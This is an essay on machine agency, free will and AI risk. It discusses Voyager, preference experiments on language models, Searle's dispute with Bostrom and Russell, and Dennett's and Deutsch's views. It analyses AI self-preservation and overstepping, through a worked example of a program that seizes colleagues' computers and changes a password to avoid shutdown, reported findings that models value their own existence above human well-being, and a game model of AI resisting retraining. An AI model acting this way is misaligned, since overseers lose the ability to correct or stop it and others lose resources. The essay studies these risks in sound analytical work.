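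List replies that a system can have free will during a phase in which it makes choices, even if it needs a prompt to enter that phase. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coast for a long time and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined beforehand. Such a drone would take initiative, which List thinks is a capacity that comes in degrees.

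The hibernation reply deals with the objection about starting, since a person woken by an alarm clock still chooses what to do that day. The reply doesn't deal with the objection about management, because a waking animal pursues its own needs, while the drone resumes the job its owners gave it. An employee might be a better comparison, since she also works on other people's goals but chooses how to do so.

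People started Voyager exploring and then left it alone, but they had to help it build a house and a portal because the version of GPT-4 that Wang and colleagues used couldn't process images. They either criticised the shape of the structure or divided the work into small steps. Nyholm's description fits the building well, but it fits the exploring only in that people started the system and wrote its goal. By 2026, some agents were going beyond the tasks people had given them.

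### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

David Chalmers views a language model as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, a position between Martela's and Keshet's. According to Tufts Now, he thinks current models are most likely not conscious, but that there is a significant chance of conscious ones within five or ten years. On a natural reading, a quasi-desire explains behaviour the way a desire does, whether or not it is a real desire. Voyager would then have a quasi-desire for iron when it digs for iron.

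Chalmers adds that the quasi-agent is a "thread" of neural network instances. This helps address Keshet's complaint that models have no unified point of view. Voyager makes many separate calls to GPT-4, and some to the weaker GPT-3.5. No single call plans, acts and learns from the result, so if anything in the system has a goal, it is the whole thread, including the library and the record of past tasks.

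The prefix "quasi" lets an engineer use an agent's quasi-desires to predict what it will do without first settling whether it has a mind. It doesn't help decide whether the agent chooses. Someone who thinks desires are whatever explains behaviour in this way will drop the prefix, while someone who thinks they require consciousness will say that a quasi-desire isn't a real desire.

### Do models have stable preferences?

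Voyager's goal was in its prompt. GPT-4 might also have had preferences from training, but the Minecraft experiments weren't designed to find them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

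They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, which gave them a probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other. They then tried to explain all the answers by giving each outcome *x* a utility, a number for how much the model values it. This number varies randomly around an average *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*), so that

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

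where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time. The closer the formula comes to the actual answers, the more coherent the preferences are.

Another sign of coherence is the absence of cycles. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. A model that made each of these choices by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and more consistent when the same comparison appeared in a different form. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems of their own, not just a collection of repeated opinions. They also report that some of these values are disturbing. For example,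 some models valued their own existence above human well-being.

One criticism is that the answers may depend on the wording. List mentions the worry that a language model may give inconsistent responses to different users or prompts, which would count against its having stable beliefs and desires. Keshet gives the example of a model that says people ought to keep their promises, but later justifies breaking them in another context and cannot reconcile the two positions.

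Mazeika and colleagues allow for this problem by averaging over both positions, but an average can also hide it. Suppose a model chooses the parrot every time it is option A and 60% of the time it is option B. The average is 80%, the same as for a model that chooses the parrot 80% of the time in either position. A model that always answers "A" comes out as indifferent, although its answers have nothing to do with the outcomes. Position alone can't easily explain the low rates of cycles, so the larger models must have been ranking the outcomes somehow. But to count as a stable preference, the ranking would have to stay the same when the outcomes are described differently, the conversation is longer or the instructions change.

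It is also unclear whose preferences these are. A model that predicted how a sensible person would answer could be coherent, since sensible people seldom have cyclic preferences. Simple obedience to the developers is unlikely to explain the disturbing values, but the models could have picked them up from stories about selfish machines.

These experiments mostly used stated preferences, which may not match what a model does as an agent. A model could consistently say that it would like a parrot and never try to get one. Researchers could test this by changing the internal state behind a preference and checking whether the agent's actions change. Anthropic's 2026 experiment on repeating or switching a choice came close, but the prompt supplied the happy or sad outcome, so the experiment didn't test a preference the model already had.

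### Having a preference and having set it

Even if a model has stable preferences, Jaeger would still object that it didn't set them. Mazeika and colleagues even changed some of a model's preferences by training it to match the values of a citizens' assembly. This made its political preferences less biased, including in situations the training hadn't covered.

But having a preference doesn't require having set it. A child who likes sweet food didn't decide to like it, but still prefers a biscuit to a sprout. If choosing required control over everything that shaped one's preferences, nobody would ever choose. List points out that judges don't require such control. They distinguish a planned crime from harm that someone causes while sleepwalking, although the planner had no control over much of what formed their character. Also, anyone who deliberately sets a preference must already prefer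 something in order to decide what to set, so tracing these decisions back eventually leads to a preference the person didn't set.

A more reasonable requirement is the ability to revise one's goals. People can do this at least sometimes. Someone who took up Minecraft to please a friend may notice that she is bored, ask herself whether the friendship depends on the game, and stop playing. Voyager can revise only its smaller goals. It can give up on the copper sword but not on discovering as many things as possible, because the software includes that goal in every request for a new task.

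A few extra lines of code could let GPT-4 rewrite the sentence. Some people would say the new goal still wasn't Voyager's own, because the dispositions that led GPT-4 to write it came from training. But the bored player didn't choose the dispositions that made her stop either. If her decision is still her own, something other than the origin of her dispositions must make it so, such as her experience of boredom or her ability to say why she stopped and stand by it.

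## Searle against Bostrom: must a dangerous machine have real motives?

People wrote the sentence that gave Voyager its ultimate goal, and philosophers can argue about whether it really wanted the iron it dug for. Searle claimed in 2014 that whether machines are dangerous depends on questions like this. He made the claim in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review in The New York Review of Books of Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had written about machines that would be far more intelligent than people and might destroy them. Searle thought such machines would be no danger by themselves, because they would have no motives.

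### Searle's argument

The central passages, which MIRI quotes in its response, amount to this:

1. A superintelligent machine will set out to destroy us only if it has a real motive for doing so, such as malice.
2. Only a conscious being has real motives.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So computers have no real motives.
5. So the prospect of computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves, is not a real danger".

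Searle uses Garry Kasparov's games against Deep Blue to illustrate the link with consciousness. Kasparov is conscious that he is playing, that he opened with a certain pawn and that a knight threatens his queen. Deep Blue is conscious of nothing, so Searle denies that it literally played chess. In a passage that *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) reprints, he says the same about a pocket calculator doing arithmetic, applying his older claim that a machine computes only relative to an observer. By this reasoning, a superintelligent computer would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", however impressive it looked from outside.

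Searle expected readers to ask why the right behaviour isn't enough, and he granted that it often is, since nobody cares whether a computer that flies aeroplanes is conscious. But he said that people who fear a malicious machine fear something that requires real malice. He found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognise, so his reassurance applies only to machines that no one has programmed with malicious intent.

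Searle's argument also covers only machines without consciousness. He still allowed, as he had in 1980, that an artificial brain could be conscious if it had the causal powers of a real one, just as an artificial heart really pumps blood. He knew of nobody in AI who had seriously tried to build one. If somebody succeeded, the machine could have real motives, and his argument gives no reason to think they would be harmless.

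### A forecast and a claim of impossibility

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, reached a similar conclusion in his 2014 Robohub essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. He argued that a machine could be evil towards people only if it had intentions and understood human goals, and that machines were nowhere near doing either. He thought the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot of the time. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, and circles where it detects dirt rattling in its suction system. But it doesn't know that people exist, and treats a person in its path like any other obstacle. Brooks thought that AI might, with spectacular luck, have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years, and that people needn't worry about malevolent AI for a few hundred years.

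Unlike Searle, Brooks was making a forecast, and parts of it now look wrong. He wrote that deep learning doesn't help a machine explain how it knows something, or work out what would follow if that thing were false. Language models now answer both kinds of question, though their explanations aren't always true. His confidence was odd even in 2014, because he cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI to show that experts only guess. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that it didn't support confident predictions in either direction.

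The Roomba is also a poor example of ignorance making a machine safe. It can't tell a person from a chair, but it is harmless because it is small and slow, and a lorry with the same limitation would kill people.

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further and argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. They made this argument in 2022 and repeat it in the second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025). They say that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can make an adequate model of such a system. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith apply this argument to the will and to consciousness, which they also think mathematics cannot model. A machine without a will can't seek power. In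 a University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), they add that every AI application rests on human intentions, even one designed to produce random outputs.

Searle imagines a man in a room whose answers pass for a native speaker's. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) differs from Searle on an important point, because it denies that a computer could ever emulate human conversation.

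The technical core of Landgrebe and Smith's case in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over many cases at once. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which the two averages differ. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.949. Anyone who kept playing because of the average over players would almost certainly lose nearly everything.

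Landgrebe and Smith argue that real life is worse than this because the patterns keep changing. A model learns from past data, and good results on similar data don't guarantee good results in a new situation. Some people reply that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the simulation would have to start from the exact state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. They also think that test scores exaggerate what current models can do. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed in a well-known programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test doesn't prove that the ability it was meant to measure is missing.

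In his review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) objects that people don't have adequate models of hurricanes or stock market crashes either. If people cope with them anyway, rough models must be enough, and a computer can have those. He also distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same type. Meteorologists can't say to the minute when a hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate realistic hurricanes. Similarly, engineers might build something with human-level intelligence without copying any particular brain.

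These objections seem right to the extent that having no guarantee of success doesn't rule success out. A machine also needn't match people at everything to harm them. Smith accepts that programs outperform people in some confined settings, and an invasive weed outcompetes wheat without any intelligence. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that the argument from complexity may support the opposite conclusion. People often build things they don't understand, and if intelligent systems are too complex to model, nobody can prove they are safe.

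### What Bostrom and Russell were worried about

Bostrom had already dealt with Searle's objection in a footnote. He disagreed with Searle and thought a superintelligent machine could have true intentionality, but added that "this seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". His definition of superintelligence also left open whether such a machine would be conscious. MIRI points out that Searle's review mentions neither passage.

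The computer scientist Stuart Russell, replying to Brooks and others, wrote that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He meant decisions that serve the machine's objective well. People presumably specify that objective, and they may do it badly because human values are hard to pin down. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with its task.

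He also made the mathematical point that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program that plans a van's journey only to minimise the delivery time will send the van past a school as fast as it can go. It does this because the children's safety isn't part of its objective, not because it has any hostility towards them.

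Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, thinks Searle has it backwards, because the danger lies in a machine's behaviour, not its inner life. A car can run somebody over without malice, and Google went to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe. MIRI's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of defective software. MIRI also imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush them. The person would care far more about where the knight was going to land than about whether Deep Blue was literally playing chess.

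Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, grants Searle everything he says about minds and still rejects his conclusion. Some chess programs adjust how they score positions by playing many games against themselves. Such a program might come to score positions more highly when both its rooks are on the c-file, although no programmer told it to. If Searle is right, the program moves its rooks there without any desire to do so. Häggström calls what it has instead a "z-desire", with *z* for "zombie". He then applies the term to Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine whose task is to make paperclips, and which forms a z-desire to wipe out humanity because people would get in its way.

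The rooks show that a program can acquire an aim that nobody gave it, without being conscious. Bostrom and Russell have a separate argument for why a machine with a harmless task would acquire an aim that harms people.

### How a harmless task can lead to harm

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. People with different aims can share an instrumental goal. A woman who wants to visit her aunt and a man who wants to rob a bank may both need money for the train. Bostrom argued that a machine whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have an instrumental reason to acquire more resources and, if it could, to remove threats to itself.

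Suppose a wildlife institute gives a planning program ten days to label recordings of birdsong. The program's score is the number of recordings it labels, and its computer can label 100 a day. On the fifth evening there is a 50% chance that a technician will switch the program off for good. The program could spend a day copying itself onto three more computers, which other staff need for their work. It could also spend a day changing a password so that the technician can't switch off any of the copies. It would label nothing on either of those days. The table gives each plan's expected score, which is the average over the two things the technician might do.

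| Plan | Days 1–5 | Days 6–10 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start labelling at once | 5 × 100 = 500 | half of 500 = 250 | 750 |
| Change the password, then label | 4 × 100 = 400 | 500 | 900 |
| Take the computers, then label | 4 × 400 = 1,600 | half of 2,000 = 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Take the computers, change the password, then label | 3 × 400 = 1,200 | 2,000 | 3,200 |

The program follows the last plan because its score, 3,200, is the highest. The staff lose three computers and can't switch the program off to get them back. But the score doesn't include computers or staying switched on, and finding the best plan takes only arithmetic. The man in the Chinese Room could do the sums and hand out the plan without knowing what it was about.

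The example assumes that the program can take the computers and change the password, that it predicts correctly what will follow, and that nobody notices and stops it some other way. If the chance of a shutdown were below 20%, changing the password would lose more labelling than it saved.

The example also assumes that a higher score is always better. If the task were to label just 500 recordings, the program could start at once and be certain to finish by the fifth evening, so it would gain nothing by taking the computers or changing the password.

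Finally, only labelled recordings count towards the score. The institute could subtract 2,500 points for taking the computers, so that the two plans that involve taking them would score 100 and 700. But the program would still change the password, because doing so would score 900 instead of 750. The institute would have to think of that as well, and of everything else it cared about that the program could affect.

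*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reprints a simpler example from a language model's training text. In that passage, a robot told only to fetch coffee can't do so if it is dead, so it will have "a strong desire" to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. The birdsong example suggests that this doesn't always follow, since a robot that nobody is likely to switch off in the next five minutes does better to just get the coffee. Russell's prediction is likewise about what capable systems tend to do over a wide range of tasks, and it has exceptions. Determining whether actual agents behave like the birdsong program requires evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

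### Which premise is wrong

The replies all dispute Searle's first premise, that a machine will set out to destroy us only if it has a real motive. Bostrom also disagrees with Searle about what mental states machines can have, but his reply doesn't depend on that disagreement. Even if motives require consciousness and no computer is conscious, the birdsong program would still take the computers.

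The premise that only something with real motives can set out to destroy people is, like the premise that only something that makes choices can compete, true almost by definition on one reading and false on another. If setting out to destroy people means intending to, Searle has shown only that computers won't destroy us intentionally, and they might still do it unintentionally. If it means steering events towards an outcome that destroys people, a system can do that without real motives. Searle needs to rule out both possibilities to conclude that there is no real danger, but he rules out only the first. His own remark about aeroplanes illustrates the problem, because a computer that can fly a plane without being conscious can also fly it into a mountain.

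Searle could reply that an unconscious machine is dangerous in the way that a cracked dam is, with no motive to rise up against anyone. The comparison is fair about the machine's lack of malice, but the machine and the dam call for different precautions. Engineers can repair a dam without considering how it might try to stop them, whereas if the staff took back one of their computers, the birdsong program could recalculate and take another. People dealing with the program would do well to predict its moves from its objective, as Dennett's intentional stance recommends, whether or not the objective is a real motive. MIRI similarly points out that campers can take sensible precautions against bears without first finding out whether bears are conscious.

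A better defence would be that an unconscious machine can't plan well enough to be a serious threat. MIRI admits it can't rule this out, because nobody knows what consciousness does for human thinking. The guess in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that planning doesn't require consciousness, just as a robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs. The comparison shows that machines can sometimes do by other means what bodies do, but not that planning is such a case.

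Searle cannot easily use this defence. As Häggström notes, Searle had admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain, and the Chinese Room depends on answers that nobody could fault. Landgrebe and Smith can use it, because they deny that machines will ever behave as people do. Their argument has its own problems, but it addresses what machines can do, which is what matters in judging whether they are dangerous.

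Luciano Floridi, whose book *The 4th Revolution* Searle criticised in the same review, shares Searle's low opinion of machine minds but not his confidence. He replied in The New York Review of Books that digital systems can't think or know anything, and called them "no cleverer than a toaster". But he thinks the pressing problem is what they can achieve anyway, now that people have adapted so much of the world to suit them.

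### Who is to blame

Searle's claim about motives is more useful for deciding who is responsible. If the birdsong program has no motives, it has no malice, and blaming it for the loss of the computers makes no sense. The blame belongs to whoever chose its score and gave it access to the network. Levine defends Searle along these lines in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. He thinks computers are as unlikely to rise up against us as tables and chairs, and that the danger comes from people misusing them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

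"Misuse" is the right word for programming robots to kill, but it fits the institute less well, since nobody there wanted to take anyone's computers. The people there were careless at most, and perhaps nobody is to blame if nobody could have foreseen what the program would do, but the computers are still gone. Landgrebe and Smith's remark that every AI application rests on human intentions has the same limitation, because acting on an intention can have results that nobody intended. Hibbard expects carelessness to be common, because he thinks people will use superintelligent machines to compete with one another and will neglect the dangers as they do so.

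Ned O'Gorman, who teaches communication at the University of Illinois, agrees in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that computers have no beliefs or desires, but he says the greater danger is already here, because people behave as though computers had them. Searle would have a good answer for a developer who blames a trading program for ruining its customers. But a technician who refused on principle to ask what the program was trying to do might not think to protect the password. It is consistent to say that the program "wants" to stay on when predicting its behaviour and to deny that it wants anything when deciding who should pay.

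### Would a machine that understood people be safe?

Searle thought that computers are safe because they understand nothing, while the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that a machine would be safe if it truly understood. If both were right, no machine would be dangerous, whether or not it understood anything.

Mitchell debated Russell on a podcast about whether the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued that a truly intelligent machine would grasp what people mean when their instructions are incomplete. A machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack ordinary people's common sense, she said, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. By the same reasoning, a truly intelligent program would know that the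 institute didn't want its birdsong labelled at the expense of everyone else's work.

Russell replied that a powerful system could have either beneficial or harmful goals. This is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom also defends: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell added that it seems very difficult to specify in advance, in a single objective, everything people mean by "good". A reader commenting on the debate drew a comparison with people, who sometimes discover that their parents wanted them to want something else and carry on wanting what they wanted before.

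So knowing what people want is different from wanting it, and the knowledge can even make things worse. A confidence trickster, for example, needs to understand his victims. Suppose the birdsong program learns enough about the staff to predict that if it takes their computers, the technician will certainly switch it off on the fifth evening unless it changes the password. The third plan in the table then scores only 1,600, while the fourth still scores 3,200. The program's better understanding of people has raised the advantage of changing the password from 600 to 1,600.

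Judging by the account of the debate, the two speakers seem to have meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to influence the future in the service of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. Her sense has some basis in ordinary usage, since people might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursued a short-sighted goal very effectively. But if intelligence includes helpfulness, it is true by definition that an intelligent machine will be helpful, just as Searle's first premise is true by definition if setting out to do something requires a real motive. People would still have to worry about very effective machines that aren't intelligent in Mitchell's sense.

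The best reply on Mitchell's behalf is that people now usually give an agent built on a language model its task as a sentence, and the agent uses what it knows about people to work out what the sentence means. Voyager got its ultimate goal this way. The birdsong program, by contrast, has a numerical score, and what it knows about people only helps it to raise that score. When a colleague says "label as many recordings as you can", she doesn't mean "by any means", and an agent that understands this has a different task from one that doesn't. Better understanding therefore changes what such an agent aims at, as well as how well it predicts people's reactions.

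This answers the stories in which a machine takes an instruction too literally, which Russell compares to the tale of King Midas. But it assumes that the agent is disposed to do what people mean. Training has to produce that disposition, and it may produce others. If training rewarded finished recordings slightly more than consideration for the staff, the agent might know that the staff would object and take the computers anyway. The comment about parents made this point. A machine may understand what people mean by their instructions without checking whether its training rewarded something they didn't mean, and correcting for it. The experiments on models' preferences, in which some models valued their own existence above human well-being, suggest that training can produce values that developers would not have chosen.

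Understanding is still useful, since even a well-disposed agent can't reliably do what people mean if it doesn't know what that is. But asking an agent whether the staff would mind losing their computers tests only whether it knows the answer. Finding out whether it would take the computers requires observing what it does when it has the opportunity.

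## Tools or persons: what Dennett, Deutsch and others propose to build

Searle thought that computers were no danger by themselves because they have no minds. Dennett considered Searle's Chinese Room a bad argument and thought that machines could have minds, but he didn't want anyone to build them. In an essay for a 2019 book, he said that people were making "tools, not colleagues" and should keep it that way. The physicist David Deutsch, writing in the same book, thought that a machine with a mind would be a person, and that people would be safest if they treated it as one. Dennett and Deutsch both accepted that a machine might one day understand and choose, but they disagreed about whether that would make it a competitor.

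### Dennett's case for tools

*Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019) is the transcript of a debate between Dennett and Chalmers in New York in March 2019. Dennett called people "robots made of robots", so he saw no obstacle in principle to making a conscious agent out of other materials. But he compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, which would be possible but foolish and far too expensive. The world already has plenty of conscious agents, and he expected artificial ones to cause more problems than they solved.

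Dennett worried mainly about responsibility, since a colleague can share in a decision and answer for it afterwards. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), he recalls asking students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The robot must understand the clauses and also have something to lose if it breaks its word. Prison would hardly trouble it, and dismantling it wouldn't kill it if somebody had kept a copy of its software. Dennett thinks such a robot would be like Superman, too invulnerable to make a credible promise. He says that people with weekly backups might likewise dive off a high bridge on Saturday, knowing that Friday's copy could carry on from Sunday.

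This is a reason to distrust an artificial colleague, but not to expect it to be hostile. Dennett thought the nearer danger came from machines without minds, and in *The Singularity* (2015) he describes it as "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Every step towards it seems sensible. A calculator is faster than a pencil, and a satnav is better than most people at keeping track of where they are. Once a program diagnoses illnesses more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. People lose the skills they no longer practise and trust the program with tasks its makers never designed it for.

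Dennett proposed heavy legal penalties for manufacturers who overlook gaps in their products, and he regarded humanlike touches in a program as false advertising. Operators would need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and to get it they would have to find the system's weaknesses in a reversed Turing test. Experiments on "potemkin understanding" suggest that this test could be hard, because a system's correct definitions can hide its weaknesses.

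Dennett also said in 2019 that the AI systems of the time weren't agents, because they couldn't be moved by reasons or reflect on their own goals. That is a stricter standard than his intentional stance, which people can usefully take towards any chess program. A program could therefore be a tool by his 2019 standard even if the best way to predict its behaviour was to treat it as having goals.

### Can useful systems do without aims?

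Stuart Russell asked Dennett, in a question sent for the debate, whether programs could occupy a middle ground between conscious beings and tools, pursuing goals with any degree of competence but experiencing nothing. Dennett agreed that they could. He said a system can test its plans before it acts and not be conscious of doing so. A ban on conscious machines would therefore not prevent anyone from building machines that pursue goals.

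Dennett's ideal was an oracle, which gives advice and leaves people to act on it. Chalmers found this a beautiful vision but doubted it was realistic. He pointed out that navigation software used to show a route for the driver to follow, and then Tesla added a button that let the car follow the route itself on some roads. He expected armies and stock traders to let AI act on its own too, because having a person approve each step slows the system down. Dennett didn't deny this pressure toward autonomy, but replied that "we're in for a very bad future indeed" if it made truly autonomous AI inevitable.

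Dennett took comfort from the difficulty of building an autonomous agent, because he thought it would take many person-centuries to turn Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, into one. Four years after he wrote this, Wang and colleagues built Voyager, which chooses tasks and carries them out without anyone approving them. Chalmers was worried about this kind of autonomy, but Voyager doesn't refute Dennett if he meant an agent that reflects on its own ultimate goal.

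An oracle doesn't guarantee that people stay in charge either. Chalmers feared that people would stop taking part in decisions, but they might also keep taking part without really deciding anything. Suppose a hospital program only recommends doses, and a nurse has to approve each one. If she has thirty patients and would need to justify every refusal, she will probably approve nearly everything. Dennett's example of the malpractice suit has the same implication.

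Many useful systems, such as diagnostic programs, don't need aims. But Dennett's proposal requires every developer to refrain from adding them, including those who would profit most from it. He acknowledged the difficulty, writing that keeping machines from becoming agents would "take some doing".

### How readily people see a mind

Dennett believed that people have an almost overpowering urge to credit machines with human powers of thought. His evidence was mostly anecdotal. Users of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, thought they were having heartfelt conversations with it. He also helped with Cog, a robot that Rodney Brooks was building at MIT, whose eyes followed visitors across the room. One of Dennett's teaching assistants shook its hand and screamed "It's alive!", though the arm was detached from the robot and clamped to a bench. Some MIT students met to discuss their moral obligations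 to Cog.

Chalmers added that in psychological experiments, the best predictor of whether people called a system conscious was whether it had eyes. Some people now think chatbots are conscious too, though they don't have eyes. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine made this claim about one of the company's chatbots and lost his job. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* describes the response when its host posted a clip of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton making a similar claim in 2026. Most people who replied still disagreed, but many more agreed or took the idea seriously than after the host's interview with Lemoine. They aren't a representative sample of the public, so this is only weak evidence that public opinion has changed.

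If it has, more people may also believe that machines have free will, since surveys have linked the two beliefs. Companies could then find it easier to blame their programs for bad decisions.

However, thinking that a machine has a mind is different from trusting it too much, though Dennett tends to treat the two as one mistake. A driver who follows a satnav into a river doesn't think the satnav is conscious, and someone who feels sorry for a chatbot may still check its arithmetic. Dennett's warning about misplaced authority depends mainly on how much people rely on machines, and whether they think machines have minds is only weak evidence of that.

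### Deutsch's disobedient machine

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch starts with how people learn from one another. A child who sees someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling can't imitate this properly without guessing that the person wants to make a fire. Adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses won't help if the right guess isn't among them, so the child has to invent new guesses and criticise them. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch thinks all new knowledge arises this way, and that a thinking machine would have to create it as people do. Goals are ideas too, so a thinker can invent, criticise and replace them. Deutsch concludes that anything that can think is a person, whatever it is made of.

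Deutsch calls a machine of this kind an "AGI", for artificial general intelligence. Programmers have improved chess programs by focusing their search ever more narrowly on moves that are likely to win. An AGI could refuse to play, give up a winning position for a more interesting one, or invent another game. Introductory textbooks describe the computer as a "Totally Obedient Moron", whereas Deutsch wants a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". In Deutsch and Siskin's recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch called AI the opposite of AGI and said that progress in one is not progress in the other.

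Deutsch still holds this view. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". It also reports that he would be convinced by a test proposed by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The explanation would need checking, though, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it described how it did arithmetic.

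Deutsch thinks that restricting an AGI would be slavery, though today's programs lose nothing when people restrict them. He considers building an AGI that couldn't help playing chess as immoral as raising a child to be mentally unable to choose their own path. An AGI treated this way would be a person entitled to rebel, and he expects that sooner or later some would. He argues that the way to avoid a robot uprising is to give AGIs full "human" rights and a place in an open society.

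Deutsch also rejects Dennett's claim that nobody could punish such a machine. A running copy needs hardware, so a machine that copies itself has to share its possessions with the copy, and a court could fine it. In any case, he says, fear of punishment isn't the main reason decent people keep their promises.

### A person with hostile aims

A free person can still be a murderer, and Deutsch accepts that there will be AGI criminals and enemies of civilisation, as there are human ones. But he sees no reason to suppose that a machine raised among mostly decent people would generally choose to become one.

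Even if we have no reason to expect a machine to be hostile, we still need a reason to expect goodwill from it. Children are usually born ready to form attachments, and their upbringing builds on that. A machine might lack that readiness. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, it could grow up among kind people and learn how they behave without becoming kind itself. Deutsch could answer that a machine able to criticise its goals would discover that cruel ones are mistaken. But that assumes good reasoning would expose cruelty as a mistake, when clever people have reasoned their way to cruelty before.

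Societies also survive their criminals partly because no criminal is vastly more capable than the police. Deutsch replies that human brains can in principle think anything an AGI can, and that technology will make up any difference in speed and memory. Even if it does, machines might get the faster hardware twenty years before people do, and a few machine criminals could do a great deal of harm in the meantime.

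Deutsch is also reassured about machines with one fixed purpose, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, because he thinks that restricting a mind to a single purpose makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. A recent proof makes this less reassuring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that an AI system proved a result of the mathematician Paul Erdős with a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply to it. Deutsch might say that the system hadn't chosen the problem, but a machine could also pursue a harmful goal inventively without having chosen it.

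### Why conflict could be the default

Deutsch wants rights for machines because he thinks they would be persons. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want to give machines some rights, conscious or not, because they think it would make people safer. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) considers AI systems that plan strategically and have goals that partly conflict with ours. These systems are powerful enough to have a chance of winning a conflict with humanity, but not to be sure of it.

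Under present law, such a system is a company's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The old system, like the birdsong program, then has a reason to resist. The police and the government would support the owner, so the system has a reason to disable them too, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack it first.

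Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between an AI and people, in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, which includes shutting down or retraining the AI. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. In each cell, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the people's.

| Before rights | People attack | People ignore |
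|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

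Only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner gains resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than being attacked. They admit that other assumptions would produce a different game, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

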